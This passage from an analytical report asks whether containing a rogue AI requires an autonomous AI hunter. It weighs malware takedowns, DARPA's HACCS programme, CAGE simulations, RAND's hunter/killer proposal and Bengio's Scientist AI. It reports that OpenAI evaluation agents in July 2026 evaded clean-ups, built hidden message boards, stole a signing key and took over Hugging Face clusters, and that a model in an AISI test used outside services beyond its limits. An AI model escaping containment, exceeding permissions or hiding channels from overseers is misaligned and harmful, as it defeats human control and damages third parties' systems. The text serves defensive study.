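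Only an owner can easily use such blunt methods. A court would be unlikely to let police erase a stranger's server just to be sure of removing one program, so police have to know each machine precisely enough to remove the malware and leave everything else alone. OpenAI could manage with less precise knowledge because it was willing to interrupt its own research and discard whole systems.

The company could also switch off the model itself, as it did when it halted all training and inference (running a trained model) on 25 July. It then removed the available copies from where researchers had kept them. The agents could act only while a computer was running their model, so as long as no copy had left the company, stopping the model also kept them from using any route or account that the responders had missed.

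The earlier clean-up, on 5 and 6 July, left the model in use. After OpenAI rebuilt the package server, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed on 6 July. Anyone checking that afternoon would have concluded that the repair had worked, but the agents reached the internet about 35 hours after the first of those failures. OpenAI also notes that the agents that devised the next message board had been trained while the earlier board and internet access were available. If the model had learned during training to look for such channels, deleting them couldn't undo that learning.

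As part of its wider response, OpenAI used its own models to search important infrastructure for vulnerabilities, but its account of 20 July describes responders carrying out the removals. So the clearest takedown of a rogue AI to date is evidence that people with ordinary administrative tools can remove one from machines they own, once they understand what they are dealing with.

### HACCS

The US military's research agency, DARPA, tried to automate takedown without help from the infected machines' owners. DARPA's *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS)* (2017) invited researchers to build software that would find infected networks, enter them and neutralise the malware. It argued that most computers in a botnet belong to neutral third parties, that responding to incidents one by one was too slow, and that existing methods of active defence were too imprecise.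 To operate at a large enough scale, the system would have to work even if the owners didn't know their machines were infected.

The programme divided the work into three technical tasks and a fourth that combined them. One group of researchers would identify infected networks from their traffic and work out which devices and software versions they contained. Another would use public descriptions of software flaws to write exploits, which are programs that gain entry through those flaws. A third would build "autonomous agents" that used the exploits to get in, then moved from device to device to reach the malware. If an agent couldn't get into the infected device, it might use a nearby device to block the malware's traffic.

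*Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS)* (Keromytis, 2017), a briefing by the programme's manager, restricts the exploits to publicly known flaws. It cites a 2015 industry finding that 99.9% of exploited vulnerabilities had been public for over a year. Known flaws are therefore often enough to get in, and using them means the government doesn't have to keep new ones secret. But a rogue AI might patch a machine it had taken over to keep others out, which would also block the defender.

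DARPA planned three phases of 16 months each, with these targets:

| Target | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's internet addresses surveyed | 5% | 25% | 80% |
| Accuracy in detecting botnets and identifying devices | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Working exploits for known flaws | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Simulated network layouts in which agents operate | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
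| Share of agent code verified | 30% | 75% | 95% |

Even 95% accuracy could send agents into many networks that had no infection. Suppose that 1% of a million networks are infected, and that the detector is right 95% of the time about both infected and clean ones. It would flag 9,500 infected networks and 49,500 clean ones, so about five in six break-ins would be mistakes. DARPA seems to have allowed for this, since it asked for agents that would shut down cleanly if they found no botnet, but the owners of the clean networks might still object to the entry.

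The safety requirements covered each step. Exploits had to be stable and harmless even if the system had misidentified the device. Researchers had to minimize side effects and measure any they couldn't avoid. Agents needed limits on where they could move and how long they could stay in a network, as well as conditions under which they would stop. DARPA wanted researchers to express these rules of operation mathematically in the second phase and prove them correct in the third. When asked about power grids and factories, Keromytis said the rules would have to determine whether and how agents could act there.

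A mathematical proof that an agent will follow its rules doesn't show that the rules are wise. If a rule allows the agent to restart any infected computer, a verified agent will restart one that is monitoring a patient, unless someone thought to exclude hospital computers beforehand. If only 95% of the code is verified, a fault in the rest could also matter, depending on what that part controls.

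Under the three-capacity test, the HACCS agents would have been on the border between automation and AI agents. They would have acted without anyone's approval, and they would have had to plan a path through networks that were partly or completely unknown to them. But people would have chosen the goal, the permitted actions and the boundaries, and the agents were supposed to persist only briefly.

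How much planning the agents would have done depends on their design. Keromytis suggested that they might learn to navigate by generalising from human operators in cyber exercises. A learned program can handle more kinds of network than a list of rules, but its behaviour is harder to prove correct. One solution would be to have the learned part propose each move and a small verified program block any move that breaks the rules, so that the agent could plan freely but only within those rules.

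Munoz's report, *DARPA sees 'rich space' for advanced AI in cyber operations*, relays acting director Peter Highnam's claim that the programme was "making strides", but gives no measurements. DARPA's own summary now lists the programme as complete and gives no results, so the targets in the table are only ambitions. HACCS is therefore good evidence of what military researchers thought a takedown without owners would require, but almost no evidence of whether it can be done.

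DARPA also left the legal problem to others. When an audience member asked whether real defence would require permission to attack, Keromytis replied that doctrine and law were outside the programme's technical scope. The finished technology would go to organisations with the authority to use it. But he also notes in his briefing that most botnet computers are outside American jurisdiction, so a court warrant from one country would not cover most of the targets.

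### Welchia

Keromytis's briefing lists Welchia among earlier attempts that showed active defence to be feasible but "unreliable and unsafe". Welchia was a worm that appeared in August 2003, a week after another worm, Blaster, began spreading through a flaw in Windows. Its unknown author may well have meant to help, since Welchia got into computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch.

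The harm came from the way the worm spread. To find more computers, each copy sent test messages to large numbers of addresses, and the traffic slowed or disabled networks that Blaster might never have reached. Suppose a company has 1,000 infected computers and each sends 200 messages a second. The company's network has to carry 200,000 extra messages every second, and each additional computer the worm patches adds to the load. The worm also restarted computers after patching them, regardless of what they were being used for.

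Emotet's uninstaller avoided this problem. Each infected machine checked a server for updates and downloaded one file, so the extra traffic was small and the police file went only to machines that ran Emotet. The police could also have withdrawn the file if it had caused damage, whereas nobody could withdraw Welchia. Its author had programmed it to remove itself in 2004, but that was too late to help a network that had failed in August 2003.

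Welchia was a worm that followed fixed instructions, not an AI agent, and it didn't revise them when networks began to fail. A more intelligent worm might have detected the damage and slowed down, so better planning could in principle make a remedy safer. But its copies would still be on other people's machines without permission, and they would stop only if they detected the right signs. HACCS dealt with this risk by limiting where each agent could go and for how long. RAND's proposed hunter/killer AI would need limits at least as strict.

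### How far malware can stand in for a rogue AI

The police operations worked because the malware followed commands from whoever controlled its servers. Emotet accepted the police file as an update, QakBot downloaded its own uninstaller, and PlugX deleted itself on command. A rogue AI might have no built-in command to delete itself, and unlike these programs, it could evaluate a change in its instructions and refuse an update it didn't trust.

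A rogue AI might still depend on a channel that a defender could use. On 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents had prepared an attack on the package server but waited for another agent's signal before launching it. A defender who controlled the message board might have withheld the signal or sent a false one. This would work only until the agents compared the message with other evidence, so it would be less reliable than a self-delete command. But it could keep them waiting long enough for people to shut down the machines.

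The PlugX takedown was also easier because the copies of the malware were alike, so the FBI could test one command and expect it to work on thousands of computers. If copies of a rogue AI have set themselves up differently, the defender may need a separate removal method for each. Most of this difficulty disappears when the machines' owner cooperates, because the owner can switch off a server without knowing how the software on it works.

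The greatest difference is that a single surviving copy of a rogue AI might be able to rebuild, so removing nearly all of the copies is much less useful. Suppose there are 50 copies and each removal independently has a 99% chance of success. The chance of removing all 50 is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so there is about a 39% chance that at least one survives. If each removal is 99.9% reliable, the chance of a survivor falls to about 5%.

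Better preparation can raise those odds without letting the removal tool plan for itself. The defender can test the tool's commands, arrange two independent ways to shut down each machine, and have hosting companies standing by. If one copy survives, people can work out where it is now and prepare a second attempt, provided it doesn't spread faster than they can work. The case for a tool that does its own planning is strongest when the copies are in unfamiliar networks, no owner will cooperate, and the surviving copies change their defences during the takedown. HACCS was designed for the first two conditions, but against malware that couldn't change its own plans.

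## Does machine speed require an agent, or only automation?

According to the argument from speed, the defender has to be an AI that acts on its own, because a defender that waits for human approval loses. A rogue AI can act every few seconds, but the person who has to approve the response may be asleep or waiting for a lawyer. By the time that person agrees to disconnect a machine, the rogue AI may have left it and taken over ten others. Hiring more people helps only a little, because each of them still needs several minutes to read and think.

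Requiring a person to approve each action can be too slow, but dropping that requirement only gives the defender autonomous action, which a nightly script already has. An AI agent also has persistence and open-ended planning, and a target's speed doesn't by itself create a need for either.

### The pace of the July attack

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the first came at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and that the campaign lasted about four and a half days, which works out at an average of one action every 22 seconds. Daily figures relayed by noze show that the pace rose from 1,135 actions on Friday 10 July to 7,677 on Saturday 11 July, when the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. At Saturday's rate, the agents would have taken another 320 actions if a manager had needed an hour to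 approve a response.

The defenders did not need to be as fast as these counts suggest, because most of the actions failed, many agents were working in parallel, and some actions were only rehearsals. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, said that every destructive command the attacker sent to cloud services used a setting that simulates the command without carrying it out (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

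The time between the attacker's major gains is a better measure. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code in a single pod to administrator-level control across several Hugging Face clusters in under 13 hours, much of it overnight between Saturday and Sunday. That is too fast for a team that won't check its alerts until Monday morning, but an on-call engineer who received an alert would have had ample time to isolate machines. Hugging Face has since introduced faster paging, which shortens the response time but still relies on a person to respond.

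A later incident shows how quickly a prepared organisation can act on its own machines. On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers during its test of an OpenAI model. The model had used real outside accounts and services beyond the limits of the test. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the related tests, isolated the machines involved and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. This case was easier than Hugging Face's because the server the model had set up on the public internet didn't work.

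### How long can each copy survive?

Delay is more costly if the target copies itself. A simple model with invented numbers shows how much delay a defender can afford. Suppose the number of copies doubles every T hours when nobody removes any, and each copy survives for D hours on average once the defender is at work. Steady doubling means that each copy makes new ones at a rate of ln 2/T per hour, where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.69. Over its lifetime an average copy makes D × ln 2/T others. If that number is below one, the copies fail to replace themselves and their number falls. The defender therefore needs

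D < T / ln 2.

If the copies double every 24 hours, D must be under about 35 hours. If they double every hour, roughly the pace in Palisade Research's experiment, D must be under about 87 minutes.

A copy's lifetime is the total time it takes to detect it, attribute it to the target, get approval to remove it, and remove it. The table gives two made-up cases, in hours, for a target whose number of copies doubles every 24 hours.

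| | Slow approval | Slow detection |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 20 | 60 |
| Attribution | 6 | 6 |
| Approval | 12 | 12 |
| Execution | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 80 |
| Total if approval takes one hour | 29 | 69 |
| Total if approval is instant | 28 | 68 |

Approval is the bottleneck in the left-hand column. With a total of 40 hours, the number of copies doubles about once a week. It halves about every four days with instant approval, and about every five if a person answers within an hour. So the defender gains nearly as much from finding a person who will answer promptly as from removing human approval.

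In the right-hand column, the copies keep multiplying even if approval is instant, because the defender takes too long to find them. OpenAI was closer to this case in July. It took 11 days to notice that its agents were back on the internet, but it began stopping the evaluation on the day of the alert.

A few well-hidden copies can also account for most of the average. Suppose nine copies in ten survive for 10 hours and the tenth, which is better hidden, survives for 400. The average is 49 hours, so the total grows. Even if the defender removed the nine easy copies as soon as they appeared, the average would be 40 hours and the total would still grow.

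The faster an AI copies itself, the less time people have to decide whether to approve action against it. If the copies double every hour and everything except approval takes 45 minutes, a person has about 40 minutes to decide. If they double every 10 minutes, the whole process has to take less than about 14 minutes, and nobody could reliably examine each copy in that time. The model probably overstates the danger of such rapid growth, since it assumes that the target never runs out of machines to copy itself to. Large AI systems need GPUs, and copying would slow down as the easily obtained ones ran out.

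### One approval for many copies

Approving each removal separately also creates a queue, which can let an outbreak that was manageable at first get out of control. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each copy can deal with 12 an hour. If the copies double every 24 hours, about 415 of them produce 12 new ones an hour, and beyond that number the reviewer falls further behind every hour. If they double every hour, she falls behind once there are more than about 17.

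The defender can avoid the queue by asking for one approval that covers a class of copies, such as every machine running a particular model under a particular set of accounts. In the slow-approval example, the defender would wait 12 hours only once. The number of copies would grow by about 41% during the wait, but after that each copy would survive only 28 hours and the number would fall. Software can compare each new copy with the description that a person approved and remove it, without an AI having to plan anything.

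If the target copies itself quickly, the defender needs that single approval before the outbreak. When copies double every hour, a 12-hour wait multiplies their number by 4,096. For action on other people's machines, the defender also needs to settle questions of consent and court authority in advance.

In July, OpenAI blocked the entire hacking evaluation and shut down a family of models. It is now developing tools to halt evaluations across the company by workload type, agent type or task. A responder using such a tool doesn't need to know how many agents are running.

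A class can include too much or too little. Shutting down the whole family of models presumably stopped some harmless research, and it still missed the checkpoint that OpenAI found on 29 July. A target that learns how the class is defined can also change until it no longer fits. The best classes are therefore ones that the target can't easily leave. For example, agents made credentials with OpenAI's stolen signing key. Cancelling those credentials one at a time would have been hopeless, but replacing the key invalidates every credential signed with it.

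### Approval, veto and rules made in advance

People can control a fast defence without approving every step. If a person must approve each step, nothing happens until she answers, and the delay protects the target. Under supervision with a veto, the software announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless somebody stops it. With rules authorised in advance, people decide which actions the software may take and under what conditions, and they review the results afterwards.

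OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for serious alerts falls between these arrangements. The experiment keeps running unless a person pauses it, though the planned automatic shutdown would turn the rule into a veto. The monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light, so up to an hour could pass before the pause. That would have been quick enough for an attack that took most of 13 hours to spread. If copies doubled every hour, the delay would use up most of the 87 minutes.

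A veto provides real supervision only if the reviewer has time to judge each action. If a program lists 100 planned actions and allows ten minutes for objections, she has six seconds for each. She would do better to set rules beforehand and review only the few cases they don't cover.

How much freedom the software should have also depends on whether people can undo its mistakes. They can reconnect a machine or issue a new password, but may not be able to recover deleted data. A defender might let software disconnect machines by rule, start a backup server unless a person vetoes it, and ask for approval before deleting anything. This can be very fast where speed matters, because disconnecting a machine usually stops the harm and gives people time to decide what to do with it.

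### Automatic isolation and revocation

Many companies already respond to attacks without waiting for a person. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, note that automated playbooks isolate machines or reinstall their software when a known sign of an attack appears. For example, a sensor might report that a program on a server is reading stored passwords. An isolation rule then checks that the server isn't on a list of exempt machines, blocks all the server's connections except one for the security team, opens a ticket and pages an engineer. This can take seconds, and every step is written in advance.

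Revoking a credential can be even more effective, because the defender doesn't have to find the target. Once a server stops accepting a stolen password, every copy of the target that was using the password loses access at the same moment, wherever it is running. But the target may have other credentials, and software can revoke only those there is reason to suspect.

Both measures are disruptive if the alarms are unreliable. The detection test described earlier raised about 10,000 false alarms a day. If each one isolated a machine for half an hour, the company would lose 5,000 machine-hours a day to interrupt 10 rogue sessions. With a decoy that raised one false alarm a day, it would lose half a machine-hour. Some mistakes are far more harmful than others, because revoking a credential might lock out a single employee or stop every payment a company makes.

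An intruder could also set off alarms on purpose to make the defender shut down its own systems. The defender can limit this by capping how many machines a rule may isolate in an hour and paging a person when the rule reaches the cap. But the cap also gives a fast intruder more time to act, so the defender has to choose which risk to accept.

### Experiments with autonomous defenders

Researchers have tested more flexible defences mainly in simulators. The best-known tests are the CAGE Challenges, competitions organised by the Technical Cooperation Program, an international defence research partnership. In CAGE 4, a team of five programs defends a simulated company network for 500 steps against a scripted attacker that tries to spread through it. The defenders can analyse a machine, plant a decoy, remove a malicious program, restore a machine from a clean copy, or block and allow traffic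 between zones. They lose points when simulated users can't work or the attacker damages a service, so scores are negative and the best possible score is close to zero.

Most CAGE defenders fall short of being AI agents by the three-capacity test. They act without approval, but they choose from a list of actions written in advance, and the exercise ends after 500 steps. *Ask the Expert* (2026) lists 54 available actions in the first challenge and 145 in the second. *COHORT* (2026) uses "agent" more broadly, for scripts with a fixed sequence of actions, programs that plan, programs that learn from trial and error, and defenders built on language models.

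Rice and colleagues reran the two CAGE 4 defenders whose code and trained models are public, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. Both had learned by trial and error in the simulator, and they scored about −191 and −131, close to their published results. A defender that does nothing scores about −6,593. So a program that acts without human approval can do very well at a task it was trained for. However, Rice and colleagues know of no company that uses a defender trained this way on a real network.

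Language models did much worse in the same simulator. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compared a team run entirely by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a team of KEEP defenders. Against several kinds of attacker, the language-model team scored −2,547 on average and the KEEP team −493. Against one attacker, the language models did worse than no defence at all. Their average run also took 78 minutes, about 104 times as long as the KEEP team's 45 seconds, so replacing a person with a language model doesn't automatically produce a defence at machine speed.

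The gap in scores is too large to be chance, although Castro and colleagues ran only two episodes per test. But the comparison put the language models at a disadvantage. KEEP had trained on the game's scoring, while the language models got a general description of the job that didn't mention points. They were told that restoring a machine disrupts its users, which may be why they avoided it. They weren't told they could wait, so a model sometimes gave a new order while the previous one was still running, and the simulator ignored the new order. The models are now old, and newer ones might do much better.

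More recently, *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) tested language models in a narrower job. Each defender reads limited records and submits a report in a fixed format, and software carries out the requested action only if it is on that defender's list of allowed actions. In 18 trials against an attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware, the defenders blocked the right network traffic and contained the attack 13 times. In four of the other trials the report failed the format check, and in one the defender chose to do nothing. A fixed rule could cover the four format failures by isolating the machine whenever a report fails the check. The trials used one attack on one small network, so they are weak evidence for a general success rate.

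*Ask the Expert* combines the two approaches. A language model recommends which machines to analyse, clean or restore, and a faster program earns extra reward in training when its choices match those recommendations. The slow model therefore influences the defence without making every decision.

### Faster orders and better information

CAGE 4 also shows that orders sent too quickly can be lost. Each action takes time in the simulator, and a restoration takes five steps. If a defender receives a new order while it is busy, the simulator discards the order without an error message, and still deducts a point if the order was to restore a machine. Rice and colleagues added a supervising program that ordered restorations on top of KEEP's or H-MARL Expert's own actions. When the program didn't check whether the defender was busy, only 61% of its orders took effect on KEEP and 36% on H-MARL Expert.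 When it waited until the defender was idle, 99% took effect.

When the supervisor sent restoration orders faster, fewer of them took effect. One version sent 77 orders per episode, as fast as it could find targets, and fewer than 15 took effect. A slower version sent about 53, and 30 took effect. The discarding of orders is a peculiarity of the simulator, but real machines also take time to restore. A defender that decides in milliseconds gains little if each repair takes an hour and the repair equipment is already in use.

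The supervising program followed a fixed rule of restoring any machine the attacker controlled. It did not act quickly, waiting at least 32 steps between orders to the same defender. Rice and colleagues also wrote a more destructive attacker, which concentrates on machines it already controls. The table gives average scores for runs in which the supervisor waited for idle moments.

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
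|---|---|---|
| Standard attacker | −187 | −136 |
| More destructive attacker | −1,116 | −843 |
| More destructive attacker, with supervisor | −491 | −428 |

The supervisor recovered about 67% of the extra loss for KEEP and 59% for H-MARL Expert. But it could read the simulator's record of which machines the attacker controlled, which no real defender could do. The result suggests that better detection might have helped these two trained defenders more than better planning, since the supervisor used only a crude rule but had perfect information.

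### Do flexible defenders cope better when the attacker changes?

Part of the sixfold increase in losses reflects an attacker that would do more damage to any defender, so not all of it is evidence that trained defenders fail against an unfamiliar attacker. Castro and colleagues found that KEEP's scores varied little among the attackers they tried, so a change in the attacker doesn't always matter much.

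Further training against the new attacker gave mixed results. Rice and colleagues continued KEEP's training three times against the destructive attacker, and its average score improved by about 72, 109 and 26 points. Against a milder version of the same attacker, one run improved the score by 70 points and two made it worse, by 52 and 124. Retraining may therefore weaken a defender, so its operators need time to test it before they rely on it.

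None of these experiments tests an adaptive attacker. The attackers choose their moves according to fixed probabilities, and they don't study the defender and change their methods during an episode, as the agents in July did. A useful experiment would let the attacker learn which rules it was facing, then compare a flexible defender with fixed rules that people could revise between rounds. Without those revisions, the comparison would understate how well fixed rules work, because sensible security teams don't leave broken rules in place.

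How often people need to revise the rules depends on how quickly the target gets round them. Suppose each new rule works until the target gets round it, and the defences then fail until people notice and write another. OpenAI's repairs of early July held for about 35 hours. If the company had needed four hours to notice the failure and respond, its defences would have worked about 90% of the time. With the 11 days it actually took to notice, they would have worked about 12% of the time. If a target got round every rule in 10 minutes, even a team that needed only four hours to respond would be protected about 4% of the time.

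If a target could defeat each new rule within minutes, people could not revise the rules quickly enough, and an AI that planned and applied the revisions would have an advantage. But the defender might be able to use a blunt rule that works whatever the target tries, as OpenAI did when it cut off its research tasks' network access. A research company can stop work for a few days while its staff decide what to do. A hospital or an electricity grid may not be able to disconnect everything, so speed is a stronger reason to use an agent there, provided the target can adapt that quickly.

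## Would an AI sent to hunt a rogue AI need as much freedom as its target?

An AI strong enough to defeat a rogue AI may be too strong for people to reliably stop. Vermeer raises this worry about RAND's hunter/killer AI, which he considers as a response to a far worse emergency than the attack on Hugging Face. In his scenario, a rogue AI has spread around the world or soon will, and poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat to human well-being and to the continuity of the US government. It might also control physical systems and keep running without human maintenance.

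Vermeer looks only at technical measures that could work worldwide and that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. He leaves out attempts to deter or persuade the AI and local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, though he thinks both are probably critical to an overall strategy.

The measures that don't rely on AI look unpromising. One is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 explosions. Buildings would shield many of the computers, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike. Another is to disable the 13 root servers behind the domain name system. This might be feasible because nine of the 12 organisations that run them are headquartered in the United States.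 Most domain name lookups would fail after about a day, but a capable AI could use numerical addresses instead. Existing copies of the AI would also survive, and people would have to hunt for them without a working internet.

Vermeer thinks AI tools are relatively more likely to be effective, but he calls them highly speculative.

### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

Digital vermin would be programs that copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that a rogue AI needs. Vermeer credits the idea to his colleague Edward Geist, who imagined digital organisms that "went feral" and escaped from simulations into real computers. Vermeer compares the vermin to malware that secretly mines cryptocurrency on other people's machines, except that vermin would use the computing power for useless calculations.

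Vermin would need to break into new systems and modify themselves fast enough to survive the rogue AI's countermeasures. Vermeer considers a kill switch desirable but optional, because stopping the rogue AI might matter more than recovering afterwards, and the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

An advantage of vermin is that they wouldn't have to recognise the rogue AI, since they would starve every other program on the machine of computing resources. For the same reason, they would also starve a hospital's software. They might not even be AI agents by the three-capacity test, because they could adapt through variation and survival, as bacteria do, without planning.

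Hunter/killer AI would be more selective, because it would remove only the rogue AI. Vermeer lists three minimum requirements for it. The hunter must be able to break into new systems, stay there and run its own programs. It must be able to disrupt, contain or eradicate an adaptable opponent with a lot of computing power. It must also remain under human control or be effectively aligned with people.

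Vermeer assumes that the skill needed to break into systems would be available, because the rogue AI would presumably already have it. He is less sure that a hunter could defeat the rogue AI and also stay under control, since it might be unable to compete without the same independence. Yet he classes the hunter as "tool AI", by which he means narrow models with their agency removed or restricted. If he is right to worry, a successful hunter couldn't meet that definition.

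But he also points out that the defender might have far more computing power. A rogue AI might have to break into scattered devices to get it, while a hunter could use whole data centres. If capability depends mostly on computing power, this advantage might make up for the constraints that keep the hunter under control.

### Four assumptions behind the trade-off

The conclusion that a hunter needs as much freedom as its target requires four assumptions to all be true: the target is everywhere, the owners of the machines can't help, constraints would make the hunter lose, and extra computing power can't make up for those constraints. Even if each assumption were 70% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be only about 24%.

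Vermeer assumes that the target is or will be everywhere, and doesn't try to show that this is likely. In Palisade Research's experiment, a model copied itself to three more countries in under three hours, but onto servers that the researchers had prepared. If a rogue AI needs machines found mostly in commercial data centres, the defender may have a list of a few hundred places to deal with. Vermeer suggests that when authorities can identify specific targets, they might do better to cut the power to a group of data centres or a region.

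Vermeer also rules out most help from owners and other governments, because he considers only what the United States could do without lengthy coordination. Governments could reduce the need for that coordination by preparing in advance. He concludes that if countries had planned together before the crisis, they could respond quickly at local, regional and national levels. The PlugX operation gives reason to doubt this, since only 10 countries went ahead with a free removal tool. But PlugX was an old worm that few officials had reason to fear, and governments might act faster against a threat to their own survival.

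Sending a hunter AI abroad could make other governments unwilling to help the defender. They would find an American program breaking into their computers in the middle of a crisis, and they might not believe the explanation. The players in the exercise run by Smith and colleagues thought the United States would need China's rapid cooperation against a rogue AI. That cooperation would be hard to get while a hunter was breaking into Chinese data centres.

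A hunter could have a lot of one kind of freedom and little of another, which the assumption about constraints overlooks by treating freedom as a single quantity. A rogue AI may choose its own goals and methods, which machines it enters, and how long it runs. A hunter needs wide freedom mainly in its methods, because nobody can foresee how the target will react inside an unfamiliar machine. People can still set the hunter's goal, list the machines it must not enter, and limit how long it stays, much as DARPA planned to do in its HACCS program.

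Such limits make the hunter less effective. If a rogue AI is running on 1,000 machines and 30 are in hospitals that the hunter may not enter, the hunter can clear at most 970. Once the target works out the rule, it may move more copies into hospitals. But the defender would then know where to look, and could send people to disconnect the machines by hand. The rule would decide the outcome only if the target could run enough copies in hospitals to do serious harm or to spread again faster than people could reach the machines. A large model would have trouble doing so, because few hospitals have many suitable chips.

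Whether computing power can make up for a constraint depends on what the constraint does. If safety checks make each copy of the hunter a fifth as productive, but the defender can run 20 times as many copies, the defender still gets four times as much work done. This doesn't help with waiting. Suppose clearing a machine takes 50 minutes of searching, which the defender can divide among n copies, and 10 minutes of waiting for a person's approval. The total is then

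10 + 50/n minutes.

This takes 15 minutes with 10 copies and 10.5 minutes with 100, but no number of copies brings it below 10 minutes. More computing power also doesn't give the hunter access to machines it isn't allowed to enter.

Where the hunter runs also matters. If it copies itself whole onto the target's machines, it is limited to their computing power, just as the rogue AI is. The defender could instead keep the planning in its own data centre and put only a small program on each machine to carry out instructions. This design makes the most of the defender's computing power and is easier to control, because people can stop the planning at the data centre. Vermeer's counterpoint therefore favours a tightly controlled hunter.

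The weakness of this design is the connection, which the target could block. The defender could also block it by shutting down the internet, a step that follows the use of AI tools in the layered defence Vermeer describes. If the connection failed, the small programs would have to stop or carry on alone.

The defender's advantage in computing power is also uncertain. Vermeer expects the rogue AI to scrounge for resources, but it would not need to if it had taken over several large data centres. His requirements for the hunter, however, assume that the target has significant computing power.

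Once a rogue AI controls a machine, the hunter has to attack that machine while the rogue AI defends it. Attackers currently have the advantage on computer networks. A RAND report by Zachary Burdette and colleagues, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, suggests that AI could reduce this advantage by helping defenders work faster and at larger scale, though attackers will always be able to get into some networks. The report is about military networks, but if the same applies to machines held by a rogue AI, a hunter could probably enter some of them but perhaps not all, and a single surviving copy might be enough for the rogue AI to rebuild.

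### An AI that only predicts

Another approach is to have an AI predict what the target will do and leave people to act on the prediction. Bengio and colleagues propose their Scientist AI mainly for scientific research, checking the actions of other AIs and helping to build safer AI systems, but a defender could use the same abilities to pursue a rogue AI.

Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model would generate theories to explain the available data, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit it well. An inference machine would then average over the theories to estimate the probability that a proposed answer to a question is correct. It would have no preferences about what happens in the world and could only give probabilities.

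Averaging across theories matters when their predictions differ widely. Suppose investigators want to know whether a copy of a rogue AI will move to Finland next. One theory, which is 60% likely, is that the target looks for the cheapest machines, and this gives Finland a 10% chance. The other, which is 40% likely, is that it looks for places where it has hidden before, and this gives Finland a 70% chance. The weighted average is 34%. A system that used only the more likely theory would estimate 10%, and the defender might leave Finland unwatched.

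The defender can also learn from unexpected results. If the copy turns up in Finland, the probability of the second theory rises from 40% to about 82%, and the next prediction will rely mostly on the target's old hiding places. Bengio and colleagues also describe using the system to suggest experiments that would best distinguish between theories, for people to carry out. In a pursuit, such an experiment might be a decoy server in a country where the two theories make different predictions.

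Scientist AI could also restrain a hunter. Bengio and colleagues suggest having it estimate the probability that an action proposed by another AI would cause harm, and block the action if the estimate is too high. For instance, a hunter might propose deleting a program on a water company's server that has a 90% chance of being a copy of the rogue AI and a 10% chance of helping to run the pumps. If the program does help to run the pumps, deleting it has a 50% chance of causing serious harm, so the overall risk is 5%. With a limit of 1%, Scientist AI would block the deletion. In cases like this, blocking protects the pumps but usually leaves a copy of the rogue AI running, so setting the limit still involves a trade-off between control and effectiveness.

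The checking system would also have to be at least as capable as the hunter, or the hunter might find a way round it. The defender would therefore need two very advanced systems, including one of a kind that nobody had built when Bengio and colleagues made the proposal. They acknowledged that researchers had tried the underlying methods only on small, specialised problems. In the short term, they planned to adapt an existing frontier model to estimate risks, which would give weaker assurances.

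### When a predictor becomes part of an agent

The main objection to this approach is that a predictor can be used to plan an agent's actions. Bengio had already pointed out in 2023 that language models with little or no agency could be turned into goal-driven systems. His example was Auto-GPT, a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for steps toward a goal and carries them out.

A pursuit can easily lead to this arrangement, in which a case file provides persistence, the predictor does the open-ended planning, and staff or their scripts act on its answers. If nobody has time to question those answers, the defender has built a hunting agent from a system that was supposed to be safe because it wasn't an agent.

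Staff who ask the AI for probabilities instead of recommendations may still be leaving the decisions to it. If they ask how likely each of 200 possible steps is to succeed and always take the likeliest, they do the same as if they had asked for the best step and followed the advice. They make a real choice only if they sometimes reject the step most likely to succeed for reasons that the question left out, such as its effect on a hospital or on relations with another country.

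Bengio and colleagues warn that even if the predictor has no goal, asking it for plans that are likely to succeed could have much the same effect as training an AI to maximise a reward. For example, the plan most likely to remove every copy of the rogue AI might shut down a regional power grid, because the question mentioned only the copies. Adding a safety rule to the question helps, but if the goal is hard to reach within the rule, the plans rated most likely to succeed may be those that exploit a loophole in it.

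Bengio and colleagues propose that the predictor keep no memory from one question to the next, so that it couldn't build up a plan of its own over time. The defender would still have all its information, because each new question can include the whole case file. They recognise that a hidden agent might work out its own situation from what the questions contain, so they suggest leaving out any mention of the AI itself or, if that isn't possible, stating in the question that the AI has no connection to the outside world.

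Another safeguard is to ask the predictor what would happen if its answer had no influence on events. This keeps it from choosing a prediction that comes true because people believe it. A forecast of what the target would do if left alone is usually of limited use in a pursuit, so the defender can include its own move in the question. For example, it can ask where the copy would go if the hosting company cut off the server at noon and nobody ever saw the answer.

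The questions must also be consistent with the predictor's evidence. If a question assumes something the evidence rules out, any probability is mathematically valid, so the system is free to choose an answer that influences events. A defender working from a log the target has tampered with could easily ask such a question by accident.

As a final technical safeguard, another copy of Scientist AI would judge whether a question or its answer is too dangerous, and withhold the answer if so. A defender asking how to get into other people's machines would constantly be refused, just as Hugging Face was when it asked commercial models to analyse its attacker's log. The operators could relax the limit for approved defenders, but anyone who stole that access would get expert help breaking into computers. Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures alone can't remove such risks, and that laws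 and international agreements are also needed.

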